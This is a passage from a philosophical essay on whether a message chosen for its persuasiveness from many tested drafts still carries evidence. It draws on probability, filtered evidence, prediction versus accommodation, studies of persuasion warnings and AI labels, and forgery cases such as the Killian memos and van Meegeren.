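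You can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy does work, so I must have been one of the lucky ones." The experimenter knows that somebody might once have primed her too, but you have learned that there is an even chance it happened to you, so you should be much less confident. This doesn't depend on disagreement, since nobody in the story need think that pet therapy fails.

By Vavova's standard, Ben needs some reason to think that the office's test made a false or misleading letter likely. Learning that the test ignored truth isn't enough. He has a little reason, because his neighbour said that a few variants overstated the danger, and he would have much more if half of them had. How far his confidence should fall depends on how often bad letters would have beaten good ones. In Vavova's example, hidden images made people read good data badly, whereas the office only chose what Ben would read and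 did not affect his judgement. He can therefore still trust himself to understand a second source.

### The genetic fallacy

Many people will see this as the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. Kahane's example is a medical theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from the self-loathing caused by a painful skin disease. Even if the theory is right, anyone who wants to reject those ideas has to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave for them.

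The charge is fair against anyone who concludes from a message's history that its claim is false. Ben would make that mistake if he decided that the vaccine must do nothing for the heart because otherwise the office would not have needed 200 letters. The letter's history does not change what the vaccine does. Debunking can also weaken the support for both sides of a dispute. Suppose Ben has a leaflet against the vaccine too, and learns that a campaign group chose it by counting how many readers cancelled their appointments. Both documents now support their conclusions less than he thought, and he is roughly back where he was before he read either.

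But the argument about Ben concerns his grounds. Kahane distinguishes whether someone's belief is justified from whether it could be. Even if there is excellent evidence that the vaccine protects the heart, and cardiologists know that evidence well, a patient whose only ground was a letter has lost most of his reason to believe it. Telling him so is not a fallacy, just as it is not a fallacy to point out that the lights are red.

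Social critics who object to a belief because of its origin have also been accused of the genetic fallacy. Raymond Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981) distinguishes this kind of criticism from criticising beliefs for being false or unsupported, or for what they do in society, such as keeping an unjust ruler in power. Geuss took the accusation seriously and explained how the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, could answer it. People would give up some of their beliefs if they knew how they had acquired them, for example if they learned that they could only have acquired them under coercion. A critic of such a belief doesn't have to argue that its origin makes it false, because she is relying on the believers' own standards for what makes a belief acceptable.

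In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams proposed testing a belief by asking whether the people who hold it would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He was thinking mainly of people who accept an unequal society as fair because those who benefit from it have taught them to. A child's belief that blood circulates can pass this test, because learning that she got it from a teacher, who got it from people who had studied the matter, gives her no reason to drop it.

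The test is useful because it doesn't assume there is anything wrong with being influenced. But its result depends on how people would react to learning where a belief came from, and people differ. A stubborn person might keep the belief whatever they learned, while an anxious person might drop a sound belief on learning that a marketing department was involved. So the test has to be based on how a sensible person would respond, which requires an account like Kahane's or Vavova's of what a sensible response is.

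The result also depends on which of Ben's beliefs we test. After learning how the message was made, he would probably keep his belief about his heart, though hold it somewhat less firmly. If he also believed that someone at the clinic had considered what a man his age most needed to know, he would give up that belief.

### Checking for oneself

Ben can repair the damage by checking the letter's claim. If he asks a heart specialist who knows the trials, his belief then rests on her answer, and the letter only drew his attention to the question. Kahane allows for this by distinguishing what first produced a belief from what sustains it. Even if a skin disease gave Marx his ideas, he might later have found good reasons for them and kept them for those reasons.

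Checking can fail to help Ben even if everything he finds is true. Kahane contrasts justifying a belief after the fact with merely rationalising it, where a motive not only prompts the search for support but also shapes the support the person comes up with. If Ben has already had the injection and only wants to hear that he did the right thing, he may stop at the first website that agrees with him. John Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a related failure. A juror has followed a trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty, but she ignores it and believes he is guilty because a coin came up heads. Ben could similarly have the specialist's answer and still hold his belief because of how vividly the letter was written.

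The check also has to be independent of the letter. Rereading the letter won't help, and would only frighten Clara again. His wife's opinion adds nothing if she got it from the same letter, and a page that a search engine ranks first because people click on it has passed a test much like the office's. He needs a source that would have told him if the claim were false.

Checking works well for facts about the heart. It works less well if the winning letter convinced Ben that skipping the vaccine would be selfish, because he can't look that up. He can think it over, but he will be relying on feelings that the letter influenced. Kahane notes that a belief's origin matters most when people have no further reasons and only their intuitions to go on.

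### From Ben's lost grounds to the office's fault

Even if Ben has lost some of his justification, it doesn't follow that the office did anything wrong. Suppose he had instead heard about flu and the heart from a careful friend, who later tells him that the journal has withdrawn the study she relied on. Her news would undercut his belief much as the neighbour's did, but she did nothing wrong by telling him about the study. And if beliefs with a bad history stay justified until the believer finds out, then the neighbour, not the office, took Ben's justification away.

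The most promising way to connect Ben's loss with a fault in the office starts from trust. Anyone who sends patients medical claims asks patients to take their word for them, and so implies that they wouldn't make the claims unless they were true. If the office knows that its procedure doesn't ensure this, and that Ben would trust the letter less if he understood the procedure, it is relying on his ignorance to get his signature. Kant similarly held in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it can't be made public.

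This argument explains what is wrong with the supplement company, which had to hide from customers how it arrived at its letter. It does not apply to every message that somebody selected for its effect. The office could print a line at the bottom of the page saying that it tried 200 versions and sent the one that got the most people to book. Many patients would sign up anyway, and those who already assume that official leaflets are tested this way would learn nothing from it. The office would then not be relying on anyone's ignorance, although it had chosen the letter in the same way. The argument also does not apply to a message like the proof, which the reader can check without trusting the sender.

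It also condemns people who never test their messages. Suppose a doctor writes to her patients about flu and the heart from a half-remembered magazine article. She chooses each point because she thinks it matters, but looks nothing up. Her patients trust her to have checked, and they would be right to believe her less if they knew she hadn't, so she has misused their trust as much as the office misused Ben's. An office that has a pharmacist check every variant before the test begins avoids this fault, but it still picks Ben's letter by its sign-up rate.

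## How much evidence is left in an argument picked to convince

A reader who learns that somebody picked a letter for its power to convince should usually trust it less, and simple probability shows how much less. The company with the doubtful supplement is an easier case than the clinic. Suppose it writes to Ben claiming that the supplement eases joint pain. Before reading the letter, he thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. He can't check anything in the letter, so his only evidence is that he finds it convincing.

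Suppose, for illustration, that each draft has a 20 percent chance of convincing a reader like Ben if the supplement works, because the copywriter can draw on good trials and satisfied customers. If it doesn't work, she has only anecdotes and coincidences to use, and the chance is 5 percent.

Suppose there are 200 companies like this one, half of them selling a supplement that works. Each writes one draft and posts it if it is convincing. The 100 good supplements yield 20 convincing letters and the 100 useless ones yield 5, so 20 of the 25 convincing letters are true, and Ben should be 80 percent confident that his is one of them. His evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, because he was four times as likely to get a convincing letter if the claim was true as if it was false. Multiplying his original odds by this ratio gives his new odds, so even odds become 4 to 1.

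If each company instead writes ten drafts and posts the best, it has nothing convincing to send only when all ten fail. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, for a good supplement, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, for a useless one. About 89 good supplements and 40 useless ones therefore get a convincing letter, and Ben should be 69 percent confident. With 100 drafts each, all 100 good supplements get one, and so do 99 of the useless ones. For n drafts, the likelihood ratio is

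(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Drafts | Chance of a convincing letter if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a convincing letter | Confidence if every draft failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 2.2 | 69% | 15% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 1.5 | 61% | 3% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 1.006 | just over 50% | 1 in 29 million |

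The letter Ben reads could be word for word the same in every row. Extra drafts can raise the chance of a convincing letter twentyfold for useless supplements, from 5 percent to nearly 100, but only fivefold for good ones. After 100 drafts, Ben would get a convincing letter whether or not the supplement works, so he learns almost nothing from getting one.

However, he should not become less confident than he was at the start, because the ratio never falls below 1. If his doctor had already made him 90 percent sure, the best of 100 letters would leave him 90 percent sure. A long search therefore undercuts the letter's support for its claim but does not rebut the claim.

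A failed search is much stronger evidence than a successful one. If the supplement works, the chance that all 100 drafts fail is about two in ten billion. If it is useless, the chance is about six in a thousand, roughly 30 million times higher. A copywriter who knows that all her drafts failed should therefore be almost certain that the supplement is useless. A success should barely change anyone's mind, because a search of 100 drafts will almost certainly succeed whether or not the supplement works.

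### Relaxing the assumptions

The 29 million is not a literal estimate, because the calculation treats every draft as a separate chance to succeed. If the 100 drafts are rewordings of one argument, and readers respond to the argument rather than the wording, the drafts will succeed or fail together, and the company has made only one try. A convincing letter should then leave Ben at 80 percent, and a complete failure should leave the copywriter at 46. If there are ten arguments with ten rewordings each, the row for ten drafts applies. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots chose each reply from at least 12 candidates, but a model will often give similar answers to the same prompt, so the effective number of tries may have been well below 12.

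Copywriters also learn from their failures. If the tenth draft of a false claim is more convincing than the first, an argument picked from ten drafts may be weaker evidence than the table shows.

Ben usually won't know how many drafts the company wrote, but even a moderate suspicion that it wrote many removes most of the letter's value as evidence. Suppose he thinks one draft and 100 drafts are equally likely. A company that writes 100 drafts nearly always has a convincing letter to send, while a company that writes one has a convincing letter only about one time in eight. So when a convincing letter arrives, the chance that it was the only draft falls from 50 percent to 11. Ben should be 80 percent confident that the supplement works if there was one draft and 50 percent confident if there were 100, so overall he should be only 53 percent confident, not the 65 percent he would get by averaging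 the two.

Ben would learn much more if he could also see the drafts the company didn't post. Each convincing draft multiplies the odds that the supplement works by 4, and each unconvincing one multiplies them by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. Of 100 drafts, an average of 20 would be convincing if the supplement works and 5 if it doesn't. If Ben learned that 20 were convincing, the odds would be over a million to one that it works, and if he learned that 5 were, they would be about 12,000 to one against. The company got excellent evidence about the supplement from its tests, but withheld nearly all of it by posting only the winning draft.

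The result also depends on how easily false claims convince the reader. Suppose Ben reads so carefully that only one draft in 1,000 could convince him of a false claim, while a true claim still convinces him 20 percent of the time. The best of 100 drafts then has a likelihood ratio of about 10, and he should be 91 percent confident. A search destroys most of the evidence only when there are enough drafts that at least one would probably fool the reader. Twenty drafts are enough if each has a 5 percent chance of fooling the reader, but 100 are too few if the chance is one in 1,000. For the pupil who checks a proof line by line, the chance is close to zero, so even a long search destroys little of the evidence.

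### Evidence that somebody has filtered

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) makes the same point with a coin. The coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and you think that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Yudkowsky flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had decided in advance to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

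Under a third rule, closer to the supplement company's, he looks for heads and names three at random whenever there are at least three. A coin that favours tails still gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70 percent of the time, so the odds that the coin favours heads are only about 1.4 to 1. The report is true and has the same wording under all three rules, but what you should believe depends on which rule produced it.

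Yudkowsky also imagines a clever arguer hired to persuade you that a diamond is in box B. The arguer may say only true things but may leave out whatever he likes. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says that your confidence should rise while the arguer keeps finding new points and drop sharply when he stops, because you then know he has no more. Similarly, if Ben knows that a company spent a fortune on testing and its best letter is still feeble, he has seen something close to a failed search. Yudkowsky thinks this is why people can trust the theory of natural selection more after listening to creationists for five minutes.

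He warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. If you already know your own side's best arguments, an opponent's careful choice of hers is no sign that you have missed further points in your favour, and her facts still count. One-sided arguments about unfamiliar subjects deserve the most suspicion, and for most patients, most medical letters are of this kind.

Economists have asked what happens when the sender expects this suspicion. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can hide data about his product's quality but can't misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when he is hiding something. Suppose products come in ten grades. A salesman with the best grade will prove it, so buyers know that a silent salesman doesn't have the best. A salesman with the second-best grade then has a reason to prove his, and so on, until only a salesman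 with the worst grade has nothing to gain from proving it. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom shows that when buyers assume the worst about anything withheld, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to take in only a few of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of those. A letter that wins a test is like a single item picked from 200. The data in the model can be more or less favourable, rather than just succeeding or failing, so an exceptionally good winner is still good news, and a mediocre one is bad news.

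The buyer in that version knows how many data the seller has. Milgrom suggested studying the case where nobody can verify that number, but he left it aside. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unravelling breaks down when the buyer doesn't know how much the seller knows. A supplement company that has run no trials and one that has run ten with disappointing results will both send letters that mention no trials, so Ben can't treat the silence as proof of bad results. A company that doesn't say how many letters it tested benefits from the same uncertainty.

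### Theories built to fit the facts

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar kind of selection. A theory accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that successful predictions gave a theory special support. John Stuart Mill replied that predictions serve to "impress the ignorant vulgar" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

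In 2003 Roger White defended the special value of prediction by comparing a theorist to an archer. If a theory fits the data, one explanation is that the theorist's methods aim reliably at the truth. But if she designed the theory to fit, her design already explains the fit, so the fit gives no evidence about her aim. The same reasoning applies to letters. If Anna's doctor chooses the points in a letter only for their importance, and a careful reader finds the letter convincing, this is some evidence that the doctor knows her subject. If a company keeps whatever convinces people, its method already explains why readers find the letter convincing.

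Critics object that a theory's claims are the same however its author arrived at them, and that any fact either agrees with those claims or doesn't. Deborah Mayo gives an example in which designing a hypothesis to fit the data does no harm. Someone who works out the average of a class's exam scores builds her claim about the average entirely from the data, but if the claim were false, it would not have fitted them.

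Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some links were likely to appear by chance. At the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, 100 independent comparisons with no real links among them would produce at least one apparent link 99.4 percent of the time, the same figure as for the useless supplement. In both of Mayo's examples, the important question is how easily the method would have produced a fit if the hypothesis were false.

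Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar conclusion by considering overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a theory that fits the data too closely will fit the errors too and predict badly. They suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a fault only when the method doesn't guard against this. They compare Annie, who built her theory from all the data, with Penny, who built hers from part of the data and predicted the rest. If we know both theories and can score each for fit and simplicity, who predicted what makes no further difference. But if we don't know the theories or the methods, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to predict better. Similarly, the number of rejected drafts matters less to a reader who can judge the argument directly.

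White thinks some advantage remains even for fully informed scientists, because they can't be certain how reliable their own standards for judging evidence are. The same caution applies to the pupil whose teacher chose the proof by how well it convinced other pupils.

Building a theory to fit existing data can also have an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who already has a theory may be tempted to fake data that support it, whereas one who designs her theory around existing data has no such motive. Similarly, the clerk who copied the facts in Ben's flu letter from a leaflet had no motive to distort them, because he had them before anyone knew which letter would win. But a supplement company that has already found its winning claim may be tempted to invent a trial to support it.

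Hiding the search makes the argument more misleading. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who passes off an accommodation as a prediction, and suggests that people object partly because she claims more support for her theory than she has. A company that presents the best of 100 letters as its only draft also claims too much support, so Ben will treat the letter as evidence with a ratio of 4 when the true ratio is 1.006.

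### How people react to warnings and labels

Few readers will do these sums, but psychologists have often studied how people respond to a warning that a persuasive message is coming. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) ran two meta-analyses of experiments in which researchers told participants, at most 15 minutes beforehand, to expect a message that went against their views. One covered attitudes measured before the message arrived, and the other covered attitudes measured afterwards. Both compared these attitudes with those of people who got no warning, or with the participants' own earlier answers.

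People warned of a message generally resisted it once they received it. Before it arrived, they strengthened their own position if the topic had immediate consequences for them, but moved towards the message if the topic mattered less. Wood and Quinn's explanation for the early agreement is that people don't like to think of themselves as gullible, and it makes it look as though the message didn't change their minds. In some earlier experiments, people went back to their original views when the experimenters cancelled the message.

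In an earlier meta-analysis cited by Wood and Quinn, Benoit (1998) combined 12 studies of attitudes after a message and found that warned people were less persuaded, with an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance. For groups of equal size, that is a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation, so warnings noticeably reduced persuasion but were far from eliminating it.

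It is hard to say whether warned people resisted too much or too little. Most of the warnings told them that someone wanted to change their minds, or what the message would argue. Anna's doctor also wants to change her patients' minds, so the intention to persuade is poor evidence of a long search. Warned people also tended to resist by thinking of arguments for their own side, which can leave someone further from the message's position than when he started. Ben has no reason to move further away merely because a letter won a test. He should go back to 50 percent and stay there unless he finds evidence against the supplement.

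Labels that identify a message as AI-written are a newer kind of disclosure. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes mixed results from earlier experiments on these labels. In one, people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human writer was an expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a health authority. But in one set of experiments, the label had hardly any effect when the messages matched the reader's personality.

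In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) report a larger test on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a good chance of working. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

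The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Participants who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, but this could easily be chance (the interval ran from −2.89 to 0.80). Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. Only older participants reacted noticeably, moving about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based messages may be persuasive whoever wrote them.

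If participants had taken "written by AI" to mean "the best of 100 drafts" and had reasoned as Ben should, most of the 9.74 points would have disappeared, but that did not happen. However, the label identified only the author, not how anyone had chosen the message, and the researchers had collected one message per policy and corrected its factual errors. Participants who ignored the label therefore made no serious mistake. The comparison with Ben is also only approximate, because support for a policy is not a probability. Someone can agree that it is unfair not to pay student athletes without trusting the author.

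A label that gave the number of drafts would be a better test. Researchers could give everyone the same letter about a supplement and tell one group that it was the only draft, another that it was the best of 10, and a third that it was the best of 100. If readers started at even odds and the rates in the table were right, careful readers would end up 80, 69 and just over 50 percent confident in the letter's claim. Readers who resent attempts to persuade them would probably react in much the same way to the labels for 10 and 100 drafts, and some might end up below 50 percent.

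## The comparison with forged evidence for a true conclusion

A detective is sure that a man stabbed his neighbour but has too little evidence to charge him. He slips a bloodstained knife into the man's coat and pretends to find it during a search. The man did stab his neighbour, so the jury that convicts him reaches the right verdict. Nearly everyone will still think that the detective corrupted the trial. Someone who objects to Ben's letter can similarly say that the letter is true and its advice is sound, but that it came about in the wrong way.

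A real case from the 2004 American presidential election divided people more. On 8 September, CBS's *60 Minutes* showed four memos that appeared to be by Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, who had commanded George W. Bush's squadron in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s and had since died. The memos suggested that Bush had neglected his duties and that Killian's superiors wanted him to overlook it. Marian Carr Knox, Killian's former typist, thought they were forgeries. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Guard Typist Recalls Memos Criticizing Bush* (2004), she also said that Killian had written memos making similar complaints, including one about a flight physical that Bush failed to take.

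The Dallas Morning News had found Knox, and the headline on Slover's *Ex-aide disavows Guard memos* gave her view of the papers as "fake but accurate in content". Some people thought the accuracy mattered more than the forgery. Media Matters complained in *Trees everywhere, forest nowhere in sight* (2004) that journalists were ignoring witnesses who confirmed what the memos claimed. CBS admitted that there were serious questions about the documents but insisted that the thrust of its report was true, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS Backs Away From Authenticity of Documents*. On 20 September its anchor, Dan Rather, apologised. CBS now said that the man who supplied the memos had given a false account of their origins, Democracy Now! (2004) reported.

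If Knox was right on both points, Media Matters was right that the forgery didn't clear Bush, since a forgery made decades later couldn't change what he did in 1972. But the memos were no evidence of what he had done. Knox's memory of what she had typed gave viewers who heard her a fairly good reason to believe the story.

### What the forger does wrong

A bloodstained knife in a man's coat is evidence against him because people who have just stabbed someone are much more likely than other people to be carrying one. The knife the detective planted would have been in the coat whether or not the man was guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Anyone who offers a trace as evidence implies that the fact it supports helped cause it. The prosecutor implies that the knife is in the coat because the man used it, and CBS implied that the memos existed because Killian had those complaints. When the trace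 is forged, the implied cause is false, and the forger hides this.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some forged evidence does track the truth. Suppose the detective plants knives only on men he is sure are guilty, and he is right nine times out of ten. A juror who knew this would learn from the knife that the detective was sure of the man's guilt. But the jurors think the knife is physical evidence, independent of anyone's opinion, so they give it far more weight than a hunch. If the detective also testifies that he suspected the man from the start, they count the same hunch twice. Similarly, Knox thought that whoever wrote the CBS memos had picked up the information from the real ones. If so, the memos did carry information about Killian's views, but viewers mistook someone else's version of those views for Killian's own words. The forger misrepresents how the evidence is connected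 to the fact, which is a fault even when there is some connection.

Nobody planted anything in Ben's letter in this sense. The clerk copied the sentence about the heart from a medical leaflet, whose writers presumably got it from trials, so the sentence is connected to the fact in the way a reader would expect. Sending the best of 200 such letters is more like showing a jury the most striking of 200 genuine exhibits, which can mislead the jury badly but isn't forgery.

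A message comes closer to forgery when the search also invents the claims. Someone who asks a language model for 200 letters without giving it any facts may get 200 made-up percentages. If the percentage in the winning letter happens to be correct, it closely resembles the knife planted in the guilty man's coat.

### Frankfurt on bullshit

For the comparison to apply to Ben's actual letter, the letter must misrepresent something else, most plausibly the sender's reason for choosing these points. When someone gives you reasons, you normally assume that she offers them because she finds them good. If the office's letter invites that assumption and the assumption is false, the letter is a kind of counterfeit advice.

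Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) gives the best-known account of speech that is fake in this way. It begins with Max Black's definition of humbug, roughly misrepresenting your own thoughts, feelings or attitudes without quite lying. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The speaker doesn't much care what the audience believes about American history, but he wants them to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country.

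Frankfurt thinks this definition comes close but misses the essential point, which he finds in a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, and she told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied with disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite like this, and he calls the reaction absurdly intolerant. But he thinks he can see what Wittgenstein, as Pascal describes him, objected to. She did feel bad, so she wasn't lying, but she wasn't even trying to describe her feelings accurately. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

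A liar has to think he knows the truth to steer people away from it, so in a sense he respects it. A bullshitter pays attention to the facts only when they affect whether he will get away with what he says. What he says may be true, and he may not be trying to deceive anyone about the facts, but he hides what he is doing by letting people think he is trying to tell them how things are. Frankfurt compares this to faking goods. A counterfeit can be an exact copy of the real thing, he writes, so what is wrong with it is how it was made, not what it is like.

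He also notes that bullshit can take great care. He writes that skilled people in advertising, public relations and politics use market research, polling and psychological testing to get every word exactly right. The outreach office works in much the same way.

But the office as a whole was not indifferent to the truth, since the clerk took care to copy the facts correctly. Prospect reads Frankfurt as implying that bullshit is true only by luck. Ben's letter was not true by luck, although it may have been luck that the most effective letter was informative. The supplement company, which would claim anything that sold, fits Frankfurt's account much better.

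Frankfurt's indifference also differs from the kind Klenk describes, because a sender can care about truth without caring whether she reveals reasons. A company that fears lawsuits may check every claim and then use whichever true claims sell. Some of Frankfurt's critics have made the related objection that a bullshitter can be careful to say only true things. A minister might avoid a question about hospital closures by reciting accurate figures about nurses' pay. Most people would call that bullshit, even if his staff had checked every figure. The minister still fits the other half of Frankfurt's account, because he misrepresents what he is doing by pretending to answer the question. This half is also more useful for judging a tested letter whose facts are correct.

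Whether someone misrepresents what he is up to depends on what his audience expects. Frankfurt contrasts bullshit with a bull session, in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to see how it feels to say them. They may care little about truth, but they all understand that nobody has to mean what he says, so there is no pretence. Likewise, a tested leaflet involves no pretence towards readers who already expect official leaflets to be tested.

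G. A. Cohen replied to Frankfurt in "Deeper into Bullshit" (2002) by describing another kind of bullshit, whose fault lies in the text. He meant academic writing that nobody could make clear, which counts as bullshit even if its author is sincere. By Cohen's test, Ben's clear and accurate letter isn't bullshit, whatever the office was thinking.

### Forged paintings

Frankfurt's remark about counterfeits implies that a thing's history can matter even when nobody can see a difference. Philosophers of art have argued about this for decades, often using the case of Han van Meegeren. *Artistic Crimes* (Dutton, 1979) describes the case. Van Meegeren, a Dutch painter, wanted revenge on the critics who had dismissed his work. He forged a Vermeer, planning to reveal the truth once they had praised it, but the forgery was so profitable that he made more. In 1937 a leading authority called the first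 forgery Vermeer's masterpiece. After the war, the Dutch authorities put van Meegeren on trial for selling a national treasure to Hermann Göring, and he confessed that he had painted it. Some critics refused to believe him.

Alfred Lessing (1965) argued in *What is wrong with a forgery?* that such a discovery makes no aesthetic difference, since the painting looks the same as before. He thought van Meegeren's work lacked originality, because Vermeer had painted this way three centuries earlier, but that this is a fact about art history and doesn't make the picture less beautiful. Arthur Koestler thought that anyone who sees no difference in a picture but rejects it on learning that it is a forgery is either confused or a snob. A defender of Ben's letter could say much the same about people who like the letter until they hear how the office chose it.

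Nelson Goodman disagreed in *Languages of Art* (1968). *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) sets out his argument that even if you can't tell an original from a forgery by looking, knowing which is which matters to you now. That knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see, and it gives you a reason to study the two pictures as training for seeing it. Goodman's example was van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer. Experts compared each new picture with the Vermeers they already accepted, so every forgery they accepted made the next one look more plausible. Once they had removed the forgeries, even an informed amateur could tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer.

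Something like this could happen with advice. If most of the medical letters that patients read had won tests, patients would gradually come to expect conscientious doctors to sound like whatever wins tests, and they would become worse at recognising such doctors. This is a reasonable worry about the spread of tested messages, but hardly a complaint about Ben's letter in particular. Goodman's main argument doesn't apply to Ben's letter either, because the letter is word for word the same as Anna's, so no amount of training would reveal a difference.

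Goodman's own distinction between two kinds of art explains why. He called arts like painting autographic, meaning that even a perfect duplicate of a work is only a copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* gives the example of Raphael's *Madonna del Granduca*, which is only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505. Literature is allographic, meaning that any accurate copy of a novel is genuine, whoever printed it. If we treat a letter as a text, then any copy of Anna's letter with the same words in the same order is also genuine. But Ben's letter can still give a false impression of who chose the words and why.

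Critics also asked why Goodman called the difference aesthetic. Allesøe thinks Goodman's criteria are more like those of an archivist who wants to file each picture under the right painter. The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* similarly objects that Goodman confused an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically relevant one. Everyone agrees that the two letters have different histories, but someone who objects to Ben's letter likewise has to show that the difference is relevant to manipulation.

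Dutton has a better answer than Goodman for art. He imagines Smith, who loves a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* for its dazzling speed, until Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring what he thought a pianist had done, and no pianist had done it. For Dutton, a forgery is one kind of misrepresented achievement. A pianist who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece she prepared in advance also misrepresents her achievement, although she wrote every note. If speeding up tapes became normal and listeners knew, they would credit the engineers, and nobody would be misrepresenting anything.

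Dutton also borrows an example from John Dewey, in which an object we have enjoyed as a primitive artefact turns out to be a natural accident. Dutton says we could still call it jagged or fragile, but no longer witty or economical. Similarly, once Ben's neighbour has told him about the test, Ben can still call his letter clear and accurate, but "thoughtful" no longer seems the right word for its choice of points.

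So a thing's history can matter without leaving a visible mark if people value the thing partly for how somebody made it. People value paintings and piano recordings partly as achievements, but few patients read a letter about flu for that reason. Whether the history of Ben's letter matters in this way therefore depends on what he wants from each part of it.

### Four kinds of content

A physical trace or a statistic is useful to a reader only because of where it came from. One of the Danish letters cited the previous year's 78 percent uptake among older people, which was informative because somebody had counted the vaccinations. If a copywriter had made up the number and happened to be right, the sentence would still have been true, but it would not have been evidence of the real rate. A reader could confirm the figure with the health authorities, but then the evidence would be their count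 rather than the letter.

The value of a witness's word also depends on its origin. Knox's statement counted as evidence because she had worked for Killian and remembered what she typed. If a campaign had written it and paid her to read it out, it would have been worthless as testimony, even if every word was true. But people can rely on what a speaker says even if she didn't choose the words or think about them. Viewers can rely on a fact that means nothing to the newsreader because an editor checked it.

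Choosing a witness's words for their effect can spoil part of her testimony and leave the rest intact. Suppose a lawyer tests "I think it was him" and "I am absolutely certain it was him" on mock juries, and tells an eyewitness to use the second because it gets more convictions. She did see the man, so her identification is still worth something. But jurors take her confidence as a sign of how well she saw him, and she sounds confident only because that wording got more convictions.

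Expressions of feeling depend on their origin even more. Suppose the outreach office finds that letters beginning "We are worried about you" get the most bookings, and puts the sentence at the top of every letter. Ben then can't learn from it whether anyone is worried. A nurse at the clinic may be worried about him, but the sentence isn't there because of her. Ben also can't fix this by checking, as he could with the uptake figure. If he asks around and finds the nurse, he will learn that somebody cares about him, but the letter still wasn't written out of concern for him.

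Testing the words doesn't always have this result. A greetings card company might test 200 messages and print the winner, and Ben's sister might then buy that card and send it because she is worried about him. The card expresses her worry, since her worry is why he got it. A message can also be manipulative when the feeling behind it is genuine. Mike, the father who told his daughter how sick with fear her parents would be if she went to New York, may have meant every word. His case is a problem for anyone who explains all manipulation as a kind of forgery, because he apparently forged nothing.

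An argument can be good regardless of how it was produced. Suppose Ben knows that the clinic's last day for flu vaccinations is Friday, and that he will be away from Saturday until the spring. A letter points out that if he wants the vaccine from this clinic this winter, he has to come by Friday. This argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Ben knows the premises and can see that the conclusion follows. The argument would be just as good whether his doctor thought of it, the office kept it because it got the most bookings, or a computer produced it by stringing words together at random. An exact copy of a valid argument is also valid, so nobody can fake one the way the detective faked evidence by planting the knife.

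But this holds only when the premises are known and the argument is valid. Most practical arguments only make their conclusions likely, and further information can overturn them. "The vaccine protects most people of your age, so you should have it" is a reasonable argument until Ben remembers that he once had a severe allergic reaction to it. The reader has to trust that the sender left out nothing important, and a test that counts only bookings gives the sender no reason to include such information. So the argument's origin matters again, even if the reader can follow every step.

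### Messages that mix them

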